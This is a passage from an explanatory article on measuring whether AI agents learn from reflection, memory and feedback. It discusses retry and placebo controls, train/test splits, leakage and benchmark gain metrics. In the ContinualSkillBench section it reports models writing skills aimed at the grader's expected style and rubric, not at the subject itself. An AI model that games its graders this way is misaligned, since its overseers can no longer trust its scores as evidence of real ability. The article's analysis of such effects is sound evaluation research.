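An agent that reflects usually also gets feedback, another attempt and more text in its context. Any of these can raise its score even if the reflection doesn't help. For example, on a multiple-choice question with four options, an agent that is told when it is wrong and guesses among the remaining options is certain to be right by the fourth attempt.

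Feedback can even determine whether reviewing helps or hurts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), GPT-3.5 reviewed and revised its own answers. On one set of questions, 75.8% of its first answers were right. When the harness used the correct answers to stop the model from revising answers that were already right, accuracy rose to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to revise, accuracy fell to 38.1%, so it must have spoiled far more right answers than it corrected wrong ones.

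Letting a model try again can help as much as giving it detailed feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on puzzles, using a program to check each solution. Depending on the run, the program listed every error, named only the first, or reported only that the solution was wrong. Repeating the question without feedback until the program accepted an answer produced similar gains.

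A fair test therefore needs a series of runs, each of which changes one thing:

| Run | Attempts | What the agent has in its context on the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | – |
| Plain retry | 2 | The task |
| Feedback | 2 | The task and the feedback |
| Placebo | 2 | The task, the feedback and an irrelevant note of the same length |
| Reflection | 2 | The task, the feedback and the agent's own reflection |

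The difference in performance between the placebo and reflection runs is the effect of what the agent wrote in its reflection. All the runs should start from the same first attempt, because otherwise luck on that attempt adds noise. They should also use about the same amount of compute, since the model calls that produce a reflection could have been used for another attempt.

### Reflection against plain retries

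In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared reflection with plain retries. They tested agents based on three small, cheap models on 640 web-page tasks from MiniWoB and 100 purchases in WebShop, with up to six attempts at each. MiniWoB changes a task's details on each attempt. All the methods shared the same first attempt. After a failure, a plain retry started over with no memory of it, while Reflexion kept its written explanations of what went wrong. Two newer methods, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, kept a running sheet of advice. Their designers meant them to carry lessons from one task to another, so Bai and colleagues adapted them to carry lessons between attempts at the same task.

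| Solved within six attempts | Plain retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniWoB: GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| MiniWoB: GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| WebShop: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| WebShop: GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
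| WebShop: GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% | 39.0% | 45.0% |

The top row shows how a test without a control can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 75.5% of the MiniWoB tasks on its first attempt and 88.9% after retries with Reflexion, an apparent gain of 13.4 points. But plain retries reached 87.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra attempts.

Bai and colleagues stress that none of these methods beat plain retries in all six settings, but that is a demanding standard. Averaged over the settings, Reflexion and ACE did about 4 points better than plain retries, and Dynamic Cheatsheet did about 2 points worse. The effect depended heavily on the model. Reflexion gained 16 points in WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano and lost 4 with GLM-4.7-FlashX, although a loss that small on 100 purchases could be chance. The comparison somewhat favours the methods with memory, because it matches the number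 of attempts but not the number of calls to the model.

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues varied how often a GPT-4o-mini agent saw its reflections. On HotPotQA, the agent got 36% of questions right on the first attempt. After five attempts, it reached 49% if it always saw its reflections and 50% if it never did. On ALFWorld, it completed 76.1% of tasks if it always saw them, 74.6% if it never did, and 81.3% if the harness hid them about a quarter of the time. None of these final differences is statistically clear.

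On ALFWorld, agents that saw their reflections repeated the exact same failed series of actions about 11% of the time, compared with 38% for agents that didn't see them. Avoiding these repeats looks useful, since none of them succeeded. But most of the changed attempts also failed, and a wrong diagnosis can keep an agent trying the wrong approach. In one WebShop task, the agent with a reflection failed all six attempts, while the agent with no memory of its failure tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

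Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², has the model divide its remaining attempts between following up its diagnosis and trying something else. VEX² beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, though these results come only from its designers.

In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) gave each method the same dollar budget instead of the same number of attempts. With GPT-4o-mini, simple step-by-step prompting with retries beat Reflexion on arithmetic puzzles, programming and HotPotQA, though they expect Reflexion to overtake it on programming with a larger budget. Retrying works only if something can recognise a wrong answer, and the shop's agent has no such check until a customer complains.

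*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) gave small coding models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, four tries at problems they had failed. The prompts contained either information about the models' errors or a placebo, which was text of the same form without the useful content. The models passed the visible tests on 10 of 40 problems with the real information and on 12 with the placebo. This is weak evidence about current agents because larger models may make better use of their errors, but the same placebo could be used to test any model.

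### ContinualSkillBench: lessons for later tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether lessons from earlier tasks help with later ones. It has five streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. Each stream runs roughly from easy to hard, and many tasks need skills that came up earlier. An early finance task is to find two cash figures in a company's accounts, and a late one is to calculate a company's cost of capital from several data files.

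Each task has three turns:

1. In the instruction turn, the agent receives the task and a list of the skills in its library. A skill is a short file of written instructions.
2. In the execution turn, it does the task, and a scorer then grades the result.
3. In the reflection turn, it reads the score and the feedback, and may write a new skill or revise an old one. Its instructions are to record general methods and not the solution to the task it has just finished.

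Guan and colleagues compared three kinds of run on three of the streams. In independent runs, the harness wiped everything before each task. In runs with context and feedback, the agent kept the record of its earlier tasks and their feedback. In runs with a skill library, it kept that record and could also write skills.

| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Independent | Context and feedback | Context, feedback and skill library |
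|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.435 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.379 | 0.655 | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.595 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finance | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.442 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Mean | 0.465 | 0.569 | 0.568 |

Keeping context and feedback raised the mean by 0.10, and adding the skill library did not raise it further. Most of the gain came from healthcare. In law and finance, the mean rose by only 0.03 with context and feedback, and by 0.04 with all three.

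More than half of GPT-5.3-Codex's gain in healthcare came from questions with one exact answer. The scores imply that there were 28 of these, of which GPT-5.3-Codex got 9 right in independent runs and 24 with context and feedback. Claude Opus 4.7 got 21 right in independent runs. GPT-5.3-Codex may therefore have known much of the medicine already and learned from the feedback what form the answers should take.

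A library of written skills did help with some types of task. When an answer had to match exactly, runs with the library beat runs with only context and feedback in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. When a program checked the result, they did at least as well in five of six. On open-ended answers graded with a rubric, they did worse in five of six. This pattern is plausible, because a checklist prevents slips in a fixed format but can make a longer answer formulaic. The advantage is small, though. In law and healthcare, the two models together got only five more of 136 exact-match answers right with the library.

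Some of the skills combine advice about the subject with advice about how the benchmark is graded, which can raise a score without making the agent any better at finance or medicine. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a finance skill that includes both checking whether figures are in thousands or millions, which would help anyone who reads accounts, and matching the style the judge expects. In a medical skill, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the grader may use a rubric, so answers should cover several aspects.

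A large skill library isn't evidence of learning either. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote 384 skills across the five streams and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205, but GPT-4o used its skills less often.

The comparison isolates the effect of the skill library, which is only part of reflection. An agent that can't write skills can still draw lessons from old feedback by rereading it. No run keeps the context but hides the feedback either, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

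### The Continual Learning Exam: one revision after feedback

The *Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, tests agents on both correcting their work on a task and learning for later ones. Professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each of which has five levels that the agent must pass in order. In one task, a team builds chips around an old version of an open-source processor. At level 1, the agent finds the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. At level 2, it uses the list of fixes to explain errors in one of the processor's counters. At level 5, it writes a notice to customers about bugs in chips already sold. To pass a level, a submission must meet every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items.

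The developers ran the whole exam twice with each of 17 combinations of model and harness. In one run, the agent could submit once per level. In the other, the agent received diagnostic feedback after a failed submission and could revise its work once. The feedback included the part of the rubric that the submission had failed, but not the exact item or the correct answer.

The revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of levels and completed 23.3% of ladders with the revision, compared with 42.2% of levels and 20.0% of ladders with a single submission.

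No run allowed a second submission without feedback, so this improvement combines the effects of both. The second submission alone could plausibly account for all of it. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing each level it reaches. It would pass 27.7% of all levels, since one failure ends the ladder. If a second submission turned one in eight failures into a pass, the agent's chance of passing each level would rise to 65%, and it would pass 32.8% of all levels. GPT-5.6 Sol's actual scores were 27.8% and 33.2%.

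The runs also differed in token use. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, by 13.2 points, but used more than twice as many tokens in the run with revisions. Chance also affects the comparison, because the agents made new first submissions in the second run. DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw harness passed slightly fewer levels when it could revise, which probably reflects ordinary variation between runs.

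The ladder score doesn't isolate the effect of learning either. Agents keep their notes and skills through all 120 tasks, and although the developers describe a stateless run, there is none to compare with.

Success rates rise along the ladder. With revisions allowed, the median system passed level 2 on 55% of the ladders where it had passed level 1, and level 5 on 80% of those where it had passed level 4. But agents reach level 5 on a median of only 14 of the 120 ladders, and those are ladders that suit them, so the rate could rise even if they learned nothing.

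The exam would allow a better test, because researchers can start an agent at any level and supply the files it needs from earlier ones. They could compare an agent that had worked through levels 1 and 2 with another that started at level 3, giving both the same files. If the first agent did better, its experience on the earlier levels would be the likely reason.

### Testing the lessons themselves

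To credit reflection with an improvement, researchers have to keep the feedback and remove only the reflection. ProductQA's ablation comes close because the expert's answers stayed in memory, and performance dropped by 1.3 points.

In a more recent example, *Hippo* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol reflects on each attempt and then compares several attempts to write general lessons. One ablation removed the reflections, so the agent wrote its lessons directly from the raw attempts and a judge's feedback. Success fell from 72.9% to 68.7% on WebArena and from 88.5% to 85.6% on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. This is fairly good evidence that reflection can help beyond feedback alone. But the agent wrote general lessons in both versions, so the drop measures only the value of reflecting on each attempt first.

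*BenchTrace* (2026) scores agents' reflections directly. It contains 1,821 annotated failures for agents to diagnose, some from MemoryArena's shopping and travel tasks, and separate cases that test whether agents improve. Comparing the diagnosis and improvement scores can help show whether an agent misunderstood its mistake or understood it but failed to act on that understanding.

Tests of whether lessons help also need placebos. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a model wrote a lesson after a good choice of tool had failed through bad luck. Agents with this lesson in memory chose the worse tool in 11.6% of later runs, compared with 0.4% for agents with an irrelevant note. Since both groups had a note in memory, the lesson's content must have caused the difference.

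The headphone shop's owner could test the note about folded sizes by tossing a coin for each customer and showing the agent the note only on heads. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, tested lessons in this way. Their agents wrote playbooks, which are collections of lessons, and the researchers sorted each playbook into eight blocks by topic. On each practice task, every block had a 50% chance of being in the agent's prompt. If $y$ is the score on a task and $z_j$ is 1 when block $j$ is included and 0 when it isn't, the block's effect is

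$$\theta_j = E[y \mid z_j = 1] - E[y \mid z_j = 0]$$

Each block is assigned to tasks at random, so the tasks that get it don't differ systematically in any other way from those that don't. Each run also tests all eight blocks at once. Even so, on tasks that an agent either passes or fails, 400 practice runs can leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. A single lesson rarely makes that much difference, so Pham and colleagues tested blocks of lessons.

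Across two memory systems, three open models and three benchmarks, agents scored an average of 54.1 out of 100 on new tasks without a playbook of lessons and 55.5 with a whole one. Pham and colleagues then had agents write several playbooks and kept the blocks that had helped on practice tasks. They compared the resulting versions, and the option of using no playbook, on further practice tasks and used whichever did best. This raised the average to 66.9, though some of the gain comes from having several playbooks to choose from. When the agents used their own judgement to pick which lessons to keep, the average was 53.8, slightly lower than with no lessons.

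## Separating training tasks from test tasks

Researchers keep test tasks separate from training tasks because an agent that has already seen the test questions can appear to have learned more than it has. A good score on the held-out tasks is stronger evidence of learning when the two sets differ more and no answers leak between them.

### Learning before the test and during it

Suppose the headphone shop has kept last year's customer questions. Before the agent serves anyone, the owner could train the model's weights on those questions, or let the agent work through them and take notes. Once the agent starts serving customers, it can also learn from them.

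Learning before the test requires a clean break between the old questions and the test questions, with no repeats and no reworded copies. The harness should also discard whatever the agent writes down during the test, because otherwise earlier test questions would help with later ones. Learning during the test needs no separate training set, since the agent learns from the test questions. Instead, memory has to start empty, and the agent has to commit to each answer before it gets feedback on that question. (ProductQA makes an exception for expert advice, which it charges for.)

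Feng and colleagues tested learning through memory and through changes to the model's weights. Their agent took the MedMCQA exam with the training questions already in memory. In ProductQA, the agent's memory starts empty, but training has already adjusted the model's weights. ProductQA therefore needs both an empty memory and products that weren't used in training.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent systems, sorts tests by whether they resemble the agent's training or introduce new tasks, new tools or a whole new environment. Using recent or private tasks makes it less likely that the agent has seen them before, but they may still be of a familiar kind.

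### New tasks of a familiar kind

The least demanding split tests the agent on new questions from a category it has already practised. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) used such a split to evaluate memory that agents had built beforehand.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | What the two sets share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 180 | 134 | The same six kinds of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere |
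| WebShop (online shopping) | 200 | 100 | The same store |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 150 | 60 | The same 30 kinds of task, in different versions |

Each agent went through ten rounds. In each round, it attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. At the end of each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on the whole held-out set. The agent could still read its memory during the test. The researchers logged the test results separately to keep them out of later rounds.

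The table shows held-out success after the tenth round, averaged over three open models and three benchmarks. The average for the agent without memory is calculated from the published scores.

| What the agent keeps | Held-out success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Written lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and written lessons | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |

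The last row is Anti-Persistence, the researchers' own design. It keeps the raw records, writes a lesson for the current task when past results suggest one would help, and deletes the lesson afterwards.

The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates these results. Agents with each kind of memory did better on average than agents with none, although agents that kept both records and lessons did worse than agents that kept only records.

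Wang and colleagues suggest that one cause is "error reproduction". Suppose the shop's agent has a note that every travel case fits folded headphones. It follows the note and recommends a case that is too small, and the record of that session includes the recommendation. Even if the owner deletes the note, the agent may later read the record and write the same note again.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent that sees a harmful lesson goes on to write more harmful lessons. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success on held-out tasks was at least 5 points lower when it retrieved the lesson than when it didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons written from sessions in which the agent had seen a flagged lesson were flagged more often than other lessons, by up to 55 percentage points.

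This association doesn't prove that one lesson caused the next. An agent tends to retrieve lessons about hard tasks when it faces hard tasks, so those lessons can look harmful even if they are correct. New lessons drawn from the same kind of task would look harmful too.

A more direct comparison varied only whether the agent stored its temporary lessons. Storing them lowered success on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7% for the weaker agent, Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The comparison can't show whether stored errors led to new ones or the agent kept rereading the original mistakes.

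Success on a split like this shows that an agent can use its experience on new cases of the same kind, but not whether the lessons hold elsewhere. In a hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues, an agent learns to keep holding an egg while heating it in the microwave. This is correct in ALFWorld, where the heating command works only on an object the agent is holding, but would be poor advice in a real kitchen.

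### Learning a task from one example

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models generalize from a single example. It has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms or checking software for vulnerable components. Each task has two to six versions with different data, numbers or wording, making 100 versions in total. A model receives the instructions and one version, then writes a skill for the task. A separate agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tries every version using that skill.

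The researchers first checked that the tasks depended on skills. They required that an agent pass each version in at most five of ten runs without a skill, and at least once with a skill written by a person.

| Source of the skill | Success |
|---|---|
| No skill | 10.2% |
| Model, in a single pass | 30.4% |
| Model, revised after trying the task | 31.1% |
| Model, revised with a teacher's guidance | 27.5% |
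| Model, using a structured procedure | 27.3% |
| Person | 74.5% |

The scores for model-written skills are averages over the six models that wrote them. The best single combination scored 38.8%, a little under halfway between the score with no skill and the score with a human-written skill.

Zhong and colleagues found that the agent did about as well on new versions as on the one the skill came from. This rules out the explanation that the skills fit the original example too closely. They seem instead to leave out something that every version needs. The result also means that including the original example, which makes up about a fifth of the versions, can't have inflated the benchmark's main score much.

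In the one setting where the researchers tried giving the model more examples, success fell from 57% with one example to 23% with three and 28% with five. Zhong and colleagues think that several examples led the model to write broader, vaguer advice. That is plausible, but the test covered only three tasks and one model. Each task has only five or six versions, so five examples left almost no new versions to test on.

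Later researchers have reused the tasks without the split. *SkillRevise* (2026) took 50 of the versions and ran each as a standalone task, carrying nothing over between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used the same 50 and notes that nobody can redraw the sample because the release leaves out the random seed. A score on these 50 tasks can show that a method writes useful skills, but not whether a skill works on a new version.

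Test tasks can also closely resemble the training tasks even when every detail is new. *SKT* (2026) uses one automated pipeline to produce 4,000 training tasks and, from a separate pool, 100 test tasks. No task appears in both sets, but any patterns the pipeline introduces can appear in both.

### New categories: ProductQA's split

ProductQA's split is stricter because the test covers product groups that were absent from training. Memorised facts about coffee machines don't help an agent answer questions about rifle scopes, so it has to learn the new catalogue from the database, its notes and the expert. A good score is therefore evidence that the skill of learning a catalogue carries over to new groups.

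The test groups otherwise resemble the training groups, with the same three types of question, the same functions, similar product tables and the same infallible expert. An agent could learn during training to query the database when asked for a recommendation, and this rule works as well for pans as for headphones. ProductQA doesn't test whether the agent could handle returns, which would require different tools and rules.

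Some of the test groups are also related to training groups. The training groups include camera lenses, dresses and gun holsters, while the test groups include camera cases, leggings and rifle scopes. The agent trained on only six of the 20 training groups, so the actual overlap may be smaller. Testing the agent on new questions about the products it had trained on would have been a useful control. The difference between that score and the main one would show how much performance the agent lost on unfamiliar products.

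The test has 14,365 questions but only six groups, so the effective sample is smaller than 14,365. Questions within a group draw on the same products and pieces of knowledge, so an agent that copes badly with pens will probably get many pen questions wrong. The table gives the total scores on short answers for each group, with the penalty for asking set at 0.3.

| Test group | Trained 13B agent | GPT-4 agent | Lead | Gain from reflection |
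|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera cases | 0.781 | 0.722 | 0.059 | 0.031 |
| Leggings | 0.801 | 0.706 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| Pans | 0.800 | 0.718 | 0.082 | 0.012 |
| Rollerball pens | 0.752 | 0.698 | 0.054 | 0.005 |
| Motherboards | 0.806 | 0.747 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| Rifle scopes | 0.763 | 0.711 | 0.052 | 0.010 |

If all the questions were independent, the trained agent's average of 0.784 would have a margin of error of about 0.006. Treating the six groups as the sample gives a margin of about 0.023. The larger margin is the better guide to how the agent would do on a new group.

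The comparison between agents is more reliable because both were tested on the same groups. On short answers, the trained agent led in all six groups, by an average of 6.7 points with a margin of error of about 1.8. On long answers, its lead ranged from 1 point for rifle scopes to 8 for leggings, and averaged 3.7 with a margin of error of about 3. The results therefore firmly support the claim that a small trained model beats GPT-4 on unfamiliar products for short answers, but only barely support it for long ones.

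Reflection helped in every group, but camera cases account for 40% of the total effect. Without that group, the average gain would be 0.9 points instead of 1.3. Feng and colleagues' example of reflection, the lesson about backpack straps, also comes from camera cases.

The researchers could also have tested the agent on fourteen of the training groups, which were not used in training. With 20 groups and a similar spread, the margin of error on the average score would shrink from 2.3 points to about 1.

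### New environments and new tools

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moved agents to environments with different rules and commands. It trained small models from 2024 by reinforcement learning in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (a crafting game) and BabyAI (a simple grid world). The table shows the change in score, in points, for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B.

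| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training added 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. A split within one environment would have suggested much better generalization, since training the same model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

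Some large effects don't show up in the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, probably because both require good search queries. Training on BabyAI lowered it from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step.

It can be hard to predict which training environments will help agents on test tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that realism and similar wording are not the main factors. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents for science tasks better than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. So in ProductQA, the resemblance between camera lenses and camera cases may matter less than the use of identical functions and question types for both.

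A split can also keep the same subject matter in training and test tasks but change the tools. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on simple questions about places and calculations, then tested it with altered tools. In one test, a tool that had multiplied by 0.5 in training multiplied by 0.1, and its description stated the new factor. In others, they replaced tool names with random codes or reversed the order in which two tools had to run.

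Agents trained on example solutions and agents trained by reinforcement learning both lost accuracy, although those trained by reinforcement learning usually lost less. Reversing the order of the tools greatly reduced accuracy for both. The agents often followed the old order even though the instructions gave the new one, apparently because they had learned a fixed sequence of calls rather than how to work one out from the documentation.

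Memory can fail in a new environment for a similar reason. A note about where the kettle is won't help in another kitchen, but a note to fill the kettle before heating it still applies. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory that separates these two kinds of note and shares only the general ones between agents. The paper tests it in ALFWorld on both familiar and held-out layouts. The held-out layouts make it harder for an agent to succeed by remembering where things are.

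Success in a new environment is good evidence of a general skill, but researchers may know only that the environment was absent from the training they controlled. WebShop and ALFWorld have been public for years, so the original model's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even their tasks.

### Recent tasks and private tasks

Tasks written after a model's training data ends offer some protection against this. If the shop begins selling headphones that came out last month, a model trained on last year's data can't have memorised their battery life. A correct answer must come from the catalogue, the agent's notes or a guess.

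However, the answer to a new task may still be in the model's training data. A customer may ask in December about headphones from 2019, and the model may have memorised reviews of them. An agent with web access can also look up an answer that somebody has posted since the model was trained. If agents do worse on newer tasks than on older ones, they may have memorised the older ones, or the newer ones may be harder. New tasks also lose their protection against memorisation when developers train the next model on newer data.

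Tasks that are never published should stay useful for longer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 200 public tasks and 100 private ones. Developers can use the public tasks to improve how their agents ask questions, and the private ones show whether the improvement carries over to unseen tasks.

A good score on private tasks doesn't show that an agent can handle a different kind of work. HiL-Bench's tasks are all software changes or database queries. They also build on older public tasks, so the code may be in a model's training data even if the missing details aren't.

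Comparing an agent's scores on public and private tasks can reveal an unfair advantage on the public ones, but only if the advantage is large. For an agent that passes about 77% of tasks, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 10 points between its scores on 200 public and 100 private tasks, so a smaller gap would be weak evidence for or against an unfair advantage.

Keeping tasks private also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes. And anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's servers has to send the tasks to that developer, so whether they stay private depends partly on what the developer does with them.

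### Four leaks and their remedies

**Memorised tasks.** Trinh and colleagues chose SWE-Bench Pro over the older SWE-bench Verified because leading models had memorised many of Verified's problems. They also check that agents almost never pass without asking, which helps exclude memorised tasks even when nobody knows what a model has read. A task should be removed if an agent can solve it without the information the benchmark is supposed to test, whether the agent memorised the answer or guessed it. SkillLearnBench's runs without a skill serve the same purpose, but its pass limit of half the runs is much looser than HiL-Bench's 5%.

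**Feedback that reveals test answers.** The expert in ProductQA replies with the correct answer to a test question, and the agent may save it. This is fair as long as later questions are different. But the fact questions about a product come from successive batches of its reviews, so some may reword earlier ones. An agent that copies the saved answer would appear to have learned about the product. Designers can remove near-duplicates, or report separately how agents do on questions whose answers are already in memory. If a benchmark measures what the agent learned before the test, designers can prevent this leak completely by freezing the memory and keeping a separate log, as Wang and colleagues did.

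**Memory left over between runs.** If the harness doesn't clear everything after the first run, the agent starts the second with notes on the same questions. Clearing the notes may not be enough, because the agent can also leave behind files, database entries or a half-finished program. *SKT* runs each test task in a new session with a new workspace. *Socratic Skill Learning* (2026) gives every task an environment that researchers can reset, and lets the agent learn from one fixed case in each family of tasks, leaving the others available for testing. A simple check for any benchmark is to reset the agent after a full run and repeat the first few tasks. If its results improve by more than chance would explain, something has survived the reset.

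**Tuning on the test tasks.** Even if the agent never sees a test answer, developers can leak information by trying many settings and keeping the one with the highest test score. Wang and colleagues' results show how much this could matter. They varied four of Anti-Persistence's settings, such as how many past attempts the agent retrieves, and scored each variant on the held-out tasks. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, the default settings scored 54.0%, against 50.7% for an agent that kept only raw records. The paper gives exact scores for eight alternatives, covering three of the four settings, and all eight scored below 50.7%. On ALFWorld, however, the same eight alternatives all beat the agent with raw records.

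If the researchers chose the defaults after seeing these scores, the WebShop advantage may be mostly luck. Even if they fixed the defaults in advance, the advantage depends on getting several settings right at once. They used a small validation set to choose one other setting, and doing the same for all of them would have settled the question.

Training can similarly reveal the kind of change a test contains. Lv and colleagues reduced their agents' performance losses on altered tools by adding disturbances to 30% of the training examples. The program that generated the disturbances had no information about the specific changes in the test. But some disturbances were messages redirecting the agent to another tool, and one of the four tests checks whether an agent follows such a message. That test therefore presented a new example of a kind of change the agent had already practised.

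## Measuring improvement during the test

Held-out tasks measure what an agent can already do when a test starts. Plotting its score from the first task to the last isn't enough to establish whether it also improves during the test. Suppose the headphone shop's agent gets 70% of questions right on Monday and 85% on Friday. It may have learned from its notes, or Friday's customers may have asked easier questions.

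A comparison with a stateless run on the same questions would show whether the improvement comes from learning. ContinualSkillBench includes stateless runs. ProductQA's falling advice rate and the Continual Learning Exam's rising pass rates have no such comparison, so they only suggest learning.

### Continual Learning Bench

Continual Learning Bench (June 2026) uses this comparison as its main measure. (Another benchmark has the same short name, CL-Bench.) In each of its six domains, the agent works through a series of tasks that share a hidden structure.

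| Domain | Tasks per run | What the agent can discover | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Matching the true list of occupied frequencies |
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the code and tests are | A working fix in few steps |
| Disease studies | 20 sets of patient data | Which traits predict survival | Better survival estimates than a simple average |
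| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, units and quirks | A correct answer after few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | How each opponent plays | Winnings |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates of products in three cities | Accurate forecasts |

Besides the shared structure, a domain needs early tasks that reveal it. It also needs what Asawa and colleagues call headroom, meaning that any system starts well below the maximum score.

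In the database domain, the agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent can run up to 15 queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers the right table and column may need one query and score 0.93, while one that has to find them again may need four and score 0.73.

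After question 20, a migration makes some of this knowledge false. The electronics table gains a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. An agent that relies on its notes can still query the old column and get a plausible number with no error message. The migration also splits a date column into year and month, deletes 30% of the original dates, and replaces one of the tables while keeping an outdated copy. The agent has to notice these changes by itself.

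### Gain and normalized gain

The gain is the difference between a system's stateful and stateless runs. A question's difficulty for that system affects both runs, so it should cancel out in the gain.

A raw gain is hard to compare across systems, because one that already scores 0.95 can't gain more than 0.05. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{stateful} - \text{stateless}}{\text{maximum} - \text{stateless}}$$

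Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and saved experience raises one system's average reward from 0.40 to 0.55. Its normalized gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. A second system rises from 0.70 to 0.75, for a normalized gain of 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. The second system gains less from experience but earns a higher final reward, so a buyer would probably prefer it, while a researcher who wants to build a better memory would study the first.

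Both numbers are therefore necessary. The benchmark also reports a normalized reward, which uses the same formula except that the stateless score always comes from GPT-5.4, so that all systems are compared with the same baseline. A negative normalized reward means that a system using its accumulated experience scored lower than GPT-5.4 did without any.

Gain can be misleading by itself. In the disease studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of 12 systems but the lowest reward. Its stateless run had scored so poorly that it had a lot of room to improve.

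### Full history against memory systems

The table shows all 12 systems, with 95% confidence intervals where available. An agent with a notepad rewrites its notes at every turn. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each task. The cost covers one run through all six domains.

| System | Normalized reward, % | Normalized gain, % | Cost |
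|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
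| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.20 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

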